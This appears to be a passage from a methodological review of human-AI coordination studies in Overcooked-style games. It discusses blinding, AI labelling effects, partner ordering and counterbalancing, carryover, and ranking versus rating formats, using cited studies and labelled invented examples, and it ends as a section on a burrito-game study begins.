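index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

A value of 1 means everyone guessed correctly, 0 is the average result of random guessing, and −1 means everyone guessed wrong. Researchers calculate it separately for each partner. The following invented example with 36 participants shows why. The first row gives the answers about the researchers' own partner, and the other two give two possible sets of answers about a comparison partner.

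| Partner | "Researchers' own" | "Comparison" | "Don't know" | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own | 20 | 8 | 8 | (20 − 8) / 36 = 0.33 |
| Comparison, case A | 8 | 20 | 8 | (20 − 8) / 36 = 0.33 |
| Comparison, case B | 20 | 8 | 8 | (8 − 20) / 36 = −0.33 |

In case A, participants can tell the partners apart better than chance, so the blinding has partly failed. In case B, they give the same answers about both partners, and the 0.33 in the first row reflects their tendency to think that any partner is the researchers' own rather than any knowledge of which is which. The index is also imprecise with only 36 participants, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.33 runs from about 0.07 to 0.60.

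Researchers with four partners may prefer to ask participants only which of the four is the researchers' own. Random guesses are then right a quarter of the time, so the formula should divide the number of incorrect guesses by three before subtracting it.

A high index doesn't prove that information leaked. In the CooT study, 18 of 36 participants ranked CooT first. If everyone had assumed that their favourite was the researchers' own, 18 would have guessed right and 18 wrong, for a corrected index of (18 − 6) / 36 = 0.33, even with no clue from a name, a colour or an experimenter. Drug trials have the same problem when patients who recover conclude that they must have received the drug. Asking participants for the reason behind their guess helps distinguish harmless inferences, such as "it played best", from possible leaks, such as "the assistant smiled when it came up". Correct guesses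 are also more worrying when they come from people who disliked the researchers' partner.

### Telling people that their partner is an AI

Participants in the Wang et al., Mayer et al. and COLE studies all knew that their partners were AI agents. Experiments with other games suggest that this knowledge changes how people behave.

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each can gain by defecting. About half the participants played with another person and half with a bot that used a learning algorithm called S++. Within each half, the researchers told some participants truthfully whether their partner was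 a person or a bot, and told the others the opposite. This separates the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of what participants were told.

Averaged over both labels, participants cooperated in 46% of their decisions with bots and 41% with humans. But the label "bot" lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, enough to cancel the bot's advantage. The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, whatever the partner had done before, and the gap persisted through round 50. Another 190 participants were advised that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but they behaved much like those told only that it was a bot.

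The label also changed the bot's behaviour. S++ keeps an estimate of the payoff it can expect, and the lower this is, the less likely it is to try for mutual cooperation. Participants defected more often when they knew they were playing with a bot, so the estimate fell further.

Just knowing that AI might be involved may change how people behave. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, studied groups of four people who made their own decisions but might have asked an AI for advice. Their main comparison involves 161 participants who were not allowed to use AI. Of these, 81 knew that the same rule applied to the whole group, and 80 knew that some of the others might be using it. Everyone played each of two games once. In a public goods game, each person had 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared pot that benefited all four. In a weakest-link game,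 each person chose how many of 20 hours to give to a joint project, and the smallest contribution determined what everyone received from it.

Participants who thought that others might use AI put in 7.39 tokens on average instead of 9.53, and 10.4 hours instead of 12.62. These are reductions of 22% and 18%. The paper gives them as about 29% and 21% because it divides by the lower figure each time. The result for hours surprised the researchers, who had predicted that AI advice would make people more confident of reaching the best outcome together.

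This evidence is weaker than that of Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues. The paper reports p = .042 for tokens and p = .031 for hours, but a two-sided t-test calculated from its published means and standard deviations gives about .07 and .05. The participants were also reacting to humans with access to AI, whereas participants in Overcooked play with the AI itself.

Other results are mixed. Atella-Suri and Kube describe an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues in which an AI made the partner's decisions in several two-player games. Trust, cooperation and coordination fell when participants knew this, but not when they were unsure whether their partner was a human or an AI. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that when people received only anonymous feedback about their group as a whole, the group's behaviour predicted their cooperation, but a partner's label did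 not.

Cooperating can cost a player money in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the weakest-link game, whereas Overcooked players share a score, so nobody gains by letting the partner down. An AI label could still matter in Overcooked, for instance by making people less willing to step aside in a corridor or more inclined to test the partner by blocking it. The size of any such effect is an open question.

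If researchers tell participants in the same words that every partner is an AI, any general dislike of AI affects all the partners. A ranking among them can still be fair, even if every rating is lower than it would be for a supposed human. But the dislike may affect some partners more than others. Unlike a fixed agent, an agent that adapts to its partner, as CooT does, may play worse with a wary participant, just as S++ became less inclined to seek cooperation.

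Knowing the partner's identity is more likely to bias comparisons between AI and human partners than comparisons among AI partners. Roessling and colleagues, for example, compared human–AI teams with pairs of humans. If participants in such a study know whether their partner is a human or an AI, some of the difference between the teams may come from that knowledge. Ratings from different studies may also differ partly because the studies described their partners differently, so it helps if researchers publish the exact wording.

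Hiding that a partner is an AI would be difficult in Overcooked, because players can watch their partner move. Players in the prisoner's dilemma experiment saw only a series of choices, which could have come from anyone. One participant in the CooT study wrote that CooT could have passed for a human in the real game, but that the behaviour-cloning partner was easy to recognise as an AI because it sometimes just stood still. If Wang and colleagues had presented all four partners as possibly human, participants would have recognised some as AIs sooner than others, and so would no longer have held the same belief about every partner.

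False labels also require deceiving participants. Atella-Suri and Kube avoided this by adding a third group of 80 people who were allowed to use AI, so they could truthfully say that others might be using it. An Overcooked study could similarly include some human partners and tell everyone that a partner may be a person or an AI.

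## The order in which partners are met

Blinding does not prevent learning effects, fatigue or carryover. Participants become more skilled with practice, which helps the partners they meet later, while fatigue puts those partners at a disadvantage. Carryover depends on which partner came before. Someone who has just played eight rounds in Coordination Ring with an agent that always walks clockwise will probably start the next block walking clockwise too, which suits some partners better than others.

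If every participant meets the partners in the same order, practice alone can reverse the results. In the following invented example, everyone meets A first and D last, and practice adds 10 points per block.

| Partner | Score with a new player | Position | Gain from practice | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | first | 0 | 55 |
| B | 50 | second | 10 | 60 |
| C | 45 | third | 20 | 65 |
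| D | 40 | fourth | 30 | 70 |

The best and worst partners swap places in the ranking. Recruiting more people would not help, since each of them adds the same bias.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), which introduced CoMeDi, kept one partner in a fixed position. In its study, 25 people played with four AI agents in random order, and eight of them also played with an expert human after finishing with all the agents. Any advantage the expert had over the agents therefore includes the benefit of the participants' earlier practice.

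### Random orders

Most studies shuffle the order of the partners separately for each participant. Liang and colleagues did this with 80 people, and *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) did it with 40, who played six rounds, each with a different agent. In the invented example, shuffling would have given each partner an average of 15 points from practice, and A would have kept its lead.

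In any one study, though, random ordering rarely puts every partner in each position equally often. With 36 participants and four partners, as in the CooT study, each partner comes first 9 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(36 × ¼ × ¾), or about 2.6. The chance that all four come first exactly 9 times is about 1 in 220. In nearly three out of four such studies, at least one partner comes first 6 times or fewer, or 12 times or more.

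If practice adds 10 points per block, this imbalance shifts the average difference between two partners by about 3 points (one standard deviation), whereas a fixed order shifts it by 10 to 30. With random order, the shift is equally likely to favour either partner, so it adds noise instead of systematic bias, and quadrupling the number of participants halves its typical size. An ordinary paired test also allows for it, because practice makes the score differences vary more from person to person, which increases the standard error.

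Wang and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they write that their random order eliminates ordering effects, but it probably protected their main result. CooT averaged 63.5 points with people, and MEP, the next best, averaged 53.0. Assuming scores rise by 10 points per block, uneven positions in the order would rarely produce a gap of 10.5 points, but they could easily produce the 2-point gap between MEP and behaviour cloning.

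Shuffling works less well if participants decide how long to play. *The Convention Gap* (2026) analyses 2,040 games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The server randomly picked one of three types of AI partner for each game, but people could stop at any time. Of the 228 participants, half played no more than two games, one played 568, and 53.5% met only one type of partner. Some may have left because they disliked their first partner, so those who met all three types may not be representative. The paper compares each person's results with different partners, but by its own account this does not remove learning, order or carryover effects.

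### Counterbalanced orders

Researchers can do better than shuffling by deciding in advance how many participants get each order. Four partners can be met in 24 orders (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and using each order equally often balances everything about the sequence. This requires a multiple of 24 participants, so it would not have worked with Wang and colleagues' 36 participants.

A Williams square needs only four orders:

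| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Order 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Order 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Order 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each partner appears once in every column, so practice helps all four equally. Each partner also comes immediately before every other partner exactly once. The rows give AB, BD and DC, then BC, CA and AD, then CD, DB and BA, then DA, AC and CB, which are all 12 possible pairs. With 36 participants, nine people would get each order.

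Rotating the partners (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) puts each of them in every position once. But B comes right after A in three of the four orders, and A never comes right after B. If A leaves people with habits that don't suit B, B's results suffer in three quarters of the sessions.

With three partners, three orders are not enough. Suppose the first is ABC, which uses the pairs AB and BC. The order that starts with B can't be BCA, because that would repeat BC, so it must be BAC. The order that starts with C can't be CAB, because that would repeat AB, so it must be CBA. But BAC and CBA both contain BA, and B comes second in both ABC and CBA. Using all six orders solves this, because each pair then appears twice and each partner comes second twice. Five partners need 10 orders and seven need 14.

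Researchers still have to assign the orders unpredictably. They can shuffle the four rows of the square, give one to each of the next four participants, and shuffle again. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) used the same idea in a between-subject Overcooked study, randomly assigning two people in every block of six to each of three conditions (text explanations, audio explanations or none). Each participant met only one condition, so there was no carryover. In a within-subject study, excluding participants upsets the balance of orders, so each replacement should get the same order as the person they replace.

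*Beyond Partner Diversity* shuffled the order of its three partners but always used the kitchens in the same order: Forced Coordination, Pipeline, Asymmetric Advantages. This is fair to the partners, since each goes through the same sequence. But it makes the kitchens hard to compare, because participants always have more practice when they reach Asymmetric Advantages than when they started the other two.

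### The State Blocking study

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, counterbalanced a much longer sequence. Their method, State-Blocked Coordination (SBC), produces varied training partners by penalising them for getting close to certain game states, such as a player standing at a particular point in a corridor. The partners learn to avoid these states as if they were blocked, and different blocks lead to different routes. The agent that people meet trains in the normal game, with these partners and with copies of itself.

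In Coordination Ring, ordinary self-play agents scored 287 points with their own copies but only 41 with agents from other training runs. SBC agents scored 333 with their own copies and 316 with agents from other runs.

Forty people then played with agents trained by SBC and six other methods: ordinary self-play, FCP, MEP, GAMMA, CEC and E3T, which trains an agent with a partner that sometimes acts at random. Each participant played one 60-second round with an agent from every method in each of five kitchens, 35 rounds in all. The agents came from five training runs per method, and participants didn't know which method had trained their partner. After each round, they rated on a seven-point scale how well they and the AI had coordinated.

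SBC had the highest scores with people in all five kitchens (p < .001). It also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest coordination ratings (p < .01 for both). Its lead in deliveries was smaller. Across the kitchens, Kang and colleagues counted an average of 2.9 deliveries per round with SBC, 2.6 with E3T, 2.1 with MEP, 1.4 with both FCP and GAMMA, and 1.2 with self-play. They don't specify whether these counts include the human's deliveries or only the agent's.

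Kang and colleagues counterbalanced the order but don't describe the scheme. The balance can't have been exact, because 40 people can't be divided equally among seven methods for the first round. A Williams design with 14 orders would have worked with 42 people.

Participants' general improvement with practice hardly affects the comparison between methods, because each method appeared in 200 rounds spread over the sessions. Suppose participants improved by one delivery between the first round and the last. Even if the researchers had simply shuffled the 35 rounds, uneven positions in the order would typically have changed the difference between two methods by about 0.03 deliveries, a tenth of SBC's lead over E3T.

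Carryover and fatigue are more of a concern. Participants could face a new partner every minute, so they had little time to drop habits that suited the previous one. They may also have tired, since they played for 35 minutes, compared with 21 in the CooT study, and answered a question after every round. The results mostly show how well each method works with someone who has just switched from another partner. This makes the study a reasonable test of zero-shot coordination but a poor one of longer teamwork.

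### When partners leave different traces

Neither shuffling nor counterbalancing removes carryover that differs between partners. Suppose that people who play with behaviour cloning, which sometimes stands still, learn to do everything themselves, and that this lowers the next partner's score by 12 points. In a Williams square, each of the other three partners follows behaviour cloning in one order out of four, so its average score falls by 3 points. Behaviour cloning never follows itself, so it gains 3 points relative to the others. Shuffling produces the same bias on average. If all four partners lowered the next partner's score by 12 points, each average would fall by 9 points and the comparison would stay fair.

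With ratings, the bias can go the other way. Participants in the CooT study rated behaviour cloning 2.0 for collaboration on average and CooT 4.0. A mediocre partner may seem good right after one that bad. This contrast would raise the ratings of the other three partners but never those of behaviour cloning, which would then look even worse by comparison.

Practice can also help some partners more than others. McDonald and Gonzalez found that team scores stayed flat over 20 rounds with a fixed self-play agent, while 18 pairs of humans improved steadily in the same kitchen. They suggest that people probably kept learning in both cases, but that the agent could do most of the cooking alone, which hid the improvement. A partner like this gains little from coming last, whereas one that relies on the human may gain a lot. Balancing the order gives both partners the same mix of new and practised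 teammates, but the result is an average over that mix, so it could hide that one partner is better for beginners and the other for experienced players.

An adaptive agent may even behave differently if a participant meets it in the sixth round rather than the first, because the participant has had more practice by then. Zhang and colleagues could estimate a partner's skill from the internal state of their CECP agents, and these estimates loosely matched participants' own reports of their Overcooked experience. In one situation in Coordination Ring, with simulated partners, a CECP agent usually put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, but preferred to walk to the other pot and complete a soup there if its partner was less trained.

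### Which of the two is adapting?

Changing the order of the blocks can't separate the participant's learning from the partner's, because both happen within a block.

*Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games* (2022) had 50 people play two 40-second games with each of five adaptive agents, in random order. The paper labels first-game scores "before adapt" and second-game scores "after adapt". The best agent averaged 26 points in the second game, significantly more than the other four. That comparison is fair, since people had played each agent once before. The labels suggest that any improvement came from the agent, but the participant had also had an extra game to learn the agent's habits.

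The CooT study has the same problem. Participants noticed that play with CooT improved, and some credited the agent with learning, but they couldn't easily tell the agent's improvement from their own. Wang and colleagues' table of human results gives one average score per partner, so it doesn't show how much scores rose within a block.

A partner that can't adapt can serve as a control. The behaviour-cloning agent in the CooT study follows the same policy in the eighth round as in the first, so any improvement with it comes from the participant. Researchers could subtract this improvement from the improvement with CooT, but this assumes that people learn equally fast with both agents, and the behaviour-cloning agent may be too erratic for them to learn much about.

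CooT with its memory erased before every round would be a better control. If scores rose by 24 points over eight rounds with the normal version and by 14 with the erased one, the record of earlier rounds would account for about 10 points. Adding this control would require either another block of more than five minutes or one fewer competing method.

### Practice rounds and statistical corrections

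People usually learn fastest at the beginning, so a few practice rounds can remove much of the effect. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, people played two games alone in each kitchen before meeting any agent there. The TALENTS study used a single-player tutorial, and *NestRL* had separate practice and trial rounds before the rounds that counted. Playing alone teaches people the rules and controls, but not how to get past someone in a corridor. Practising with an AI partner teaches that too, but it may leave habits that suit some of the tested partners better than others.

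Yu and colleagues did the most to keep early learning out of the scores. More than 90% of their participants had never played Overcooked, and they could try out all four agents for as long as they liked before ranking them and then playing 24 scored games. This practice probably removed most of the early learning from the scores. But participants already knew the agents when the scored games began, so the scores don't measure how well an agent works with someone who has never played with it.

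Researchers can also correct for position in the analysis, with a model such as

score = participant's skill + effect of the partner + effect of the position + random variation

The statistical model estimates how much people improve by the second, third and fourth blocks and removes that gain from the comparison. With four positions, this adds only three numbers to estimate. But it assumes that practice helps people equally with every partner, which the results of McDonald and Gonzalez make doubtful. Letting the gain differ between partners adds nine more numbers, which can't be estimated precisely from a few dozen participants.

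Some researchers first test whether position matters and ignore it if the result isn't significant. Zhu et al. (2026) ran such a test in *Choose Your Agent*, a counterbalanced study of negotiation games with three kinds of AI assistance. The 81 participants averaged a scaled surplus of 0.556 in their first game, 0.557 in the second and 0.611 in the third. The difference between the first and third games was not significant (p = .096), and the paper concludes that counterbalancing had effectively dealt with ordering biases. But the 95% confidence interval for that difference, recalculated from the published t-value, runs from a loss of 0.01 to a gain of 0.12, so the data are compatible with both no learning and an improvement of more than 20%. Counterbalancing also spreads any learning evenly across the kinds of assistance rather than removing it, so a difference between positions would not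 have meant that the design had failed.

*ParallelPilot* (2026), which tests a tool for supervising several AI coding agents at once, interprets a similar result more carefully. It compared 16 people's ratings from their first and second sessions and found no significant differences, but warns that such a small sample doesn't rule out learning or carryover. With 16 people, a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about three quarters of a standard deviation. Including session order in the statistical model is safer, whatever the test shows.

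A last option is to analyse only the first block, where there is no carryover from an earlier partner and random assignment makes the comparison fair. But this turns the CooT study into a between-subject study with about nine people per partner. If scores vary between participants with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half of that variance comes from general skill, the standard error of the difference between two partners rises from 3.3 points to 9.4. The first block is therefore more useful as a check than as the main analysis. If a partner leads overall but trails badly among people who met it first, carryover or practice may explain its lead.

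### Learning as part of the result

A study that leaves no room for human learning, which these designs treat as a nuisance, can underestimate how well people work with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about tasks in which an AI helps people classify images, predict outcomes or write code. The reanalysis appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026.

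Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 studies in a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), to check whether participants had been able to learn. The meta-analysis had found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The studies typically had a single session and no practice, with a median of 30 trials. Only 10 of the 74 gave outcome feedback, which tells participants the correct answer. Only three of those ten reported how people's use of the AI changed over time, while the others averaged over all trials.

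The reanalysis measures synergy as the difference in performance between the human–AI team and the better of the human or the AI alone, in standard deviations (Hedges' g). Positive values mean the team did better.

| Studies | Synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
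| AI explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Among studies in which the AI explained its advice, synergy was 0.60 higher in those with feedback than in those without (95% credible interval 0 to 0.94). Among studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right.

idw's press release *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) describes the earlier verdict on human–AI teams as overly pessimistic. The evidence for this is tentative. Both intervals for studies with feedback include zero, and the estimate for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 of the 370 results. None of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so something else about the studies that gave feedback may explain the difference. Berger and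 colleagues call for experiments that vary it.

Overcooked differs from these tasks because players see every delivery and collision as it happens. This constant feedback gives them more opportunity to learn than participants had in most of the 74 studies. But averaging over rounds hides this learning, just as averaging over trials does. The game software already records every round, so researchers could easily plot the team score for each partner against the round number. If the lines for two partners cross, the better partner depends on whether the player is a beginner or has already played for half an hour.

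## Asking participants to rank their partners

Even if participants meet the partners in a fair order, the question format limits what they can report. Someone who found one partner excellent and three hopeless can submit the same ranking as someone who liked all four but slightly preferred one. Researchers in this field mostly use five formats: a full ranking after the last partner, a list that grows with each new partner, a choice after every pair of partners, a single favourite, and ratings on a fixed scale.

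### Full rankings

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha et al., 2025) describes an agent trained mainly on the combinations of kitchen and training partner that it handled worst. Twenty people from a local student community played with this agent and three others in five kitchens that were new to the agents. In each session, participants ranked the four agents once by how collaborative they were and once by personal preference.

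A full ranking compares every pair of partners in one question. Ranking four partners gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking seven, as in *ZSC-Eval*, gives 21. Researchers can extract these comparisons afterwards, as Yu and colleagues did to make a grid showing how much people preferred each partner to each of the others. But participants may struggle to tell seven partners apart. They can probably name the best and the worst, while the order in the middle may be close to guesswork.

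You et al. summarised the rankings by giving each agent 4 points for first place, 3 for second, 2 for third and 1 for last, then averaging the points. Their own agent had the highest average on both questions. The four agents' averages always add up to 10, so one agent's average can rise only if another's falls.

In the hardest kitchen, all four agents scored about the same, which the paper attributes to participants having different preferences. That may be right, but 20 people with no preference would also produce similar averages if they had to rank the agents. Ratings would help distinguish these cases, because people with strong but opposing preferences would each give some agents high marks and others low ones.

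### A list that grows

Adding partners to the ranking one at a time, as in the CooT study, makes some comparisons easier. Participants compare the second partner with the first as soon as they have played with both, rather than in a single ranking after the fourth. Comparing the fourth partner with the first is equally difficult either way, because more than a quarter of an hour has passed since the participant last played with the first.

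The drawback is that participants may leave early rankings in place even if they no longer agree with them. Someone who ranked the first partner above the second may change their mind after seeing what the other two can do. Wang and colleagues had participants confirm the whole list at the end, which gave them a chance to correct it, but people in a hurry may just click "Submit".

### Choosing between two partners

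Strouse and colleagues asked participants to compare their two partners after every two rounds, both played in the same kitchen, while they still remembered both partners well. Participants could prefer either partner, strongly prefer either, or state no preference. Ten answers from each of the 114 participants make up to 1,140 judgements. The five methods compared form ten pairs, so each pair would have received about 114 judgements if all came up equally often.

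Participants preferred FCP to every other method (p < .05 for each). They also preferred an agent trained with a model of human play to one trained in a population of agents (p = .003), although the two did not differ significantly in deliveries.

Unlike a ranked list, pairwise comparisons can record that a participant has no preference between two partners. They can also record contradictions, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A contradiction may be a sign of careless answers, but it can also reflect real preferences if the three comparisons took place in different kitchens.

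The main drawback is the extra time. If the CooT study had given participants two fresh blocks for each of its six pairs, they would have played 12 blocks, or 64 minutes instead of 21. One-minute rounds keep the session short but leave an agent like CooT no time to adapt.

*Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* saved time by having each participant play with only two agents, COLE and one drawn at random from four others. At the end, participants compared the two on three seven-point scales, where 1 strongly favoured the first agent, 7 strongly favoured the second, and 4 meant no preference. The paper converts the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the strongest preference for COLE and 0.5 is no preference.

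| Question | COLE vs self-play | COLE vs PBT | COLE vs FCP | COLE vs MEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent cooperates more fluently? | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Which did you prefer playing with? | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Which did you understand better? | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

With 130 participants, each column is based on about 32 people, none of whom compared two agents other than COLE. MEP did better than FCP in comparisons with COLE, which suggests that people would prefer MEP to FCP, but nobody played with both.

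The paper interprets the scores against self-play to mean that participants believed COLE would do better with a probability of over 80%. But these numbers are average ratings, not probabilities. Assuming the conversion is linear, a score of 0.67 could mean that everyone slightly preferred COLE, or that two thirds strongly preferred COLE and one third strongly preferred the other agent.

### A single favourite

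The main results table of the CooT study counts only the partner each participant ranked first. CooT came first for 18 people, MEP for 8, and HSP and behaviour cloning for 5 each. These counts are easy to understand, but they leave out what participants thought of the partners they didn't rank first. HSP and behaviour cloning tied on first places, for example, but participants gave HSP higher average ratings for collaboration (2.7 against 2.0) and adaptivity (2.2 against 1.8).

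A partner can even have the most first places and be unpopular with most people. In this invented example, 20 participants rank four partners:

| Participants | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | A | B | C | D |
| 6 | C | B | D | A |
| 5 | B | C | D | A |

A has the most first places, but 11 of the 20 people ranked it last. Under the scoring system used by You and colleagues, B averages 3.25 and A only 2.35. A is worth offering if users can pick their own partner, because nine people like it best, but B is the better choice if everyone has to play with the same one. Wang and colleagues also published a chart of the full rankings, where readers can check whether many people ranked a partner first while many others ranked it last.

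### Ratings

A Likert rating is about one partner at a time, so participants don't have to put partners in order. Participants in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, the CoMeDi study, rated four agents in two kitchens and never ranked them. After two games with an agent, they marked their agreement with eight statements on a seven-point scale. The statements covered whether the agent:

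- followed the participant's lead
- frequently blocked the participant
- was consistent
- always acted reasonably
- was someone the participant would like to collaborate with again
- acted like a human
- earned the participant's trust in its decisions
- was better at the game than the participant

Each participant gives 64 ratings. They can rate two agents equally or give all four a low rating, whereas a ranking always puts one partner first, even if nobody would want to play with any of them again.

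In Coordination Ring, CoMeDi did best on all eight statements. It may have been better in every respect, but people who enjoy playing with an agent may also rate it generously on points they hardly noticed. The statement about blocking is a partial check because agreeing with it is unfavorable to the agent, so someone who agrees with all eight statements is probably not reading them.

People also compare partners without being asked. One participant in the CoMeDi study commented that an agent was "somehow worse than S", apparently another agent. A participant who gives a rating of 3 may therefore mean that the agent was worse than the last one, rather than bad.

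### What the question is about

The wording of the question matters as much as the format. In the CooT study, participants read in both the consent form and the instructions that they would rank the agents by performance. The ranking screen used "cooperation ability" instead, and the paper describes the result as the partner people preferred most. These are three different criteria, and some comments show how they can lead to different rankings.

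One participant wrote that CooT was good at the game but refused to adapt to the participant's strategy. This person could rank CooT high for performance and low for cooperation. Another noted CooT's slow start but expected that "we'll become a great partner in a near future". The slow start would lower this participant's ranking of CooT for the games so far, but a ranking based on willingness to play again would also reflect the improvement they hoped for.

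A question about the overall collaboration experience is broader still, because it covers how the participant felt as well as what the partner did. A person who had just mastered the controls might report a good experience with a mediocre partner. Asking about "cooperation ability" focuses participants on the partner, but they have to decide for themselves what counts. Some may judge by the score, which was on the screen throughout, and others by how often they had to step aside.

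The COLE study shows that rankings can change with the question asked. COLE scored 0.85 against FCP on preference but 0.78 on fluency and understanding. Against PBT, it scored 0.70 on preference and 0.63 on understanding. Some people apparently preferred COLE without finding it easier to understand.

The COLE study also asked participants after each game whether they and the agent had good teamwork, whether the agent contributed to the team's success, and whether they understood its intentions. In Coordination Ring, participants answered slightly more favorably about MEP than COLE, even though they preferred COLE when they compared the two after all five kitchens. The paper suggests that because people could easily adapt to MEP's fixed route, they wrongly thought they understood its intentions and overestimated its contribution. They may have overestimated its contribution, but people who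 could predict where MEP would walk did understand its intentions, at least well enough to avoid a collision.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using the same wording in the instructions, on the ranking screen and in the paper. If they care about two qualities, they can ask about both, as You et al. did with collaborativeness and preference.

### Ties, memory and the first partner

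A strict ranking records a preference even when a participant has none. One participant in the CooT study described two of the partners as "quite similar" but still had to put one above the other. Participants who see no difference may choose at random or leave the figures where the software put them. Suppose that 12 of 36 participants see no difference between two partners, and that the software adds each new figure at the bottom of the list. If all 12 leave it there, the study records 12 preferences for whichever partner came earlier. Randomising the order of partners keeps this from favouring one method on average, but the study still records 12 preferences that the participants don't have. Letting participants place two figures side by side would solve the problem.

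Memory affects the formats differently. In a ranking at the end, participants remember the last partner clearly but may remember only one thing about the first, such as a long standoff in a corridor. This could help or hurt the first partner, depending on what they remember. Participants in the study by Yu and colleagues could avoid the problem by going back to any of the agents before ranking them. In the CooT study, participants could have checked the comments they wrote after each block if the final screen had shown them.

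The first partner also tends to become the standard for the others. A participant in the CooT study described one partner as "better than first" and another as much like the first. People have nothing to compare the first partner with, so they may give it a middling rating to leave room on both sides. If it turns out to be the worst of the four, its rating may be too high, or the participant may have to squeeze the other three into the top of the scale.

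Rankings are less affected than ratings by which partner comes first. If a bad first partner makes all three later ones look better by the same amount, the order of those three stays the same. With ratings, researchers can show participants all their answers side by side at the end and let them revise. Participants in the CoMeDi study played solo practice games, so they could at least compare the first agent with having no partner.

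### The same ranking with different ratings

A ranking doesn't show how far apart the partners are. In the invented example below, two groups of participants all rank the partners in the same order. They also rate the statement "I would like to play with this partner again" from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. For simplicity, everyone within a group gives the same ratings.

| Partner | Rank in both groups | Points for rank | Rating in group 1 | Rating in group 2 |
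|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The two groups have identical first-choice shares, average points and pairwise results. But group 1 would happily play with A, B or C and wouldn't mind D, while group 2 wants to play only with A. If A became unavailable, group 1 would lose little by switching to B, but group 2 would have to play with a partner it dislikes.

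Rank points don't show this because adjacent ranks are always the same number of points apart. In group 2, the gap between A and B is three times the gap between B and C.

Ratings measure these distances only roughly. People in group 1 may be more generous, which would explain their higher ratings overall. If their generosity adds the same amount to every rating, it can't explain why the gap between A and B is 1 point in one group and 3 in the other. The top of the scale might explain that difference, since people in group 1 could not give A more than 7 however much they liked it. A step from 6 to 7 may also mean more to a participant than a step from 3 to 4.

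The CooT study shows a milder version of the same effect. CooT received 18 first-place rankings and MEP received 8, but CooT's average rating for adaptivity was only 0.2 points higher (3.1 against 2.9). For collaboration, the difference was 0.6 points (4.0 against 3.4). Many of the participants who ranked CooT first may have preferred it only slightly.

### Choosing a format

The best format depends on the decision that the answers have to support:

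- **A full ranking** suits a study with a handful of clearly different partners and little time for questions, especially if participants can replay a partner before deciding.
- **A growing list** suits long blocks like those in the CooT study, where people would otherwise have to remember the first partner until the end before comparing it with anything.
- **Choices between pairs** suit short rounds and partners that are hard to tell apart, because participants can judge each pair straight away and say that they see no difference.
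- **A single favourite** is enough when each user will be able to choose a partner and researchers want to know which ones to offer.
- **Ratings** are necessary for finding out whether a partner is good enough to use, or what people liked and disliked about it.

Researchers can combine a ranking with ratings with little extra effort, as Wang and colleagues did. This works best when one of the ratings uses the same wording as the ranking. Wang and colleagues could have asked participants to rate each partner's cooperation ability and then rank the partners by it. If a participant rates MEP above CooT but ranks CooT first, the software can show the mismatch and have the participant choose the right answer before leaving.

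## Testing rankings statistically, and the limits of small samples

One partner will nearly always come out ahead, even if participants rank the partners at random. Researchers use significance tests to check whether a lead is too large to attribute to chance. These tests give a p-value, the probability of seeing differences at least this large if participants had no real preference. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05. But a p-value doesn't show how strong a preference is or how many people share it, and with a few dozen participants both can remain very uncertain.

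### The burrito study

Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) applied the usual sequence of tests to a set of rankings in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*. Their game resembles Overcooked, but players make burritos and see only the seven-by-seven grid of squares around their own cook, so the partner is often out of sight. Their method, PIP (Predicting Intention of Partner), trains an agent to estimate where an unseen partner is and what that partner will do next. They compared PIP with GAMMA and GOAT. GOAT uses the same kind of generative model as GAMMA but searches it for training partners that play well with copies of themselves and badly with the agent.

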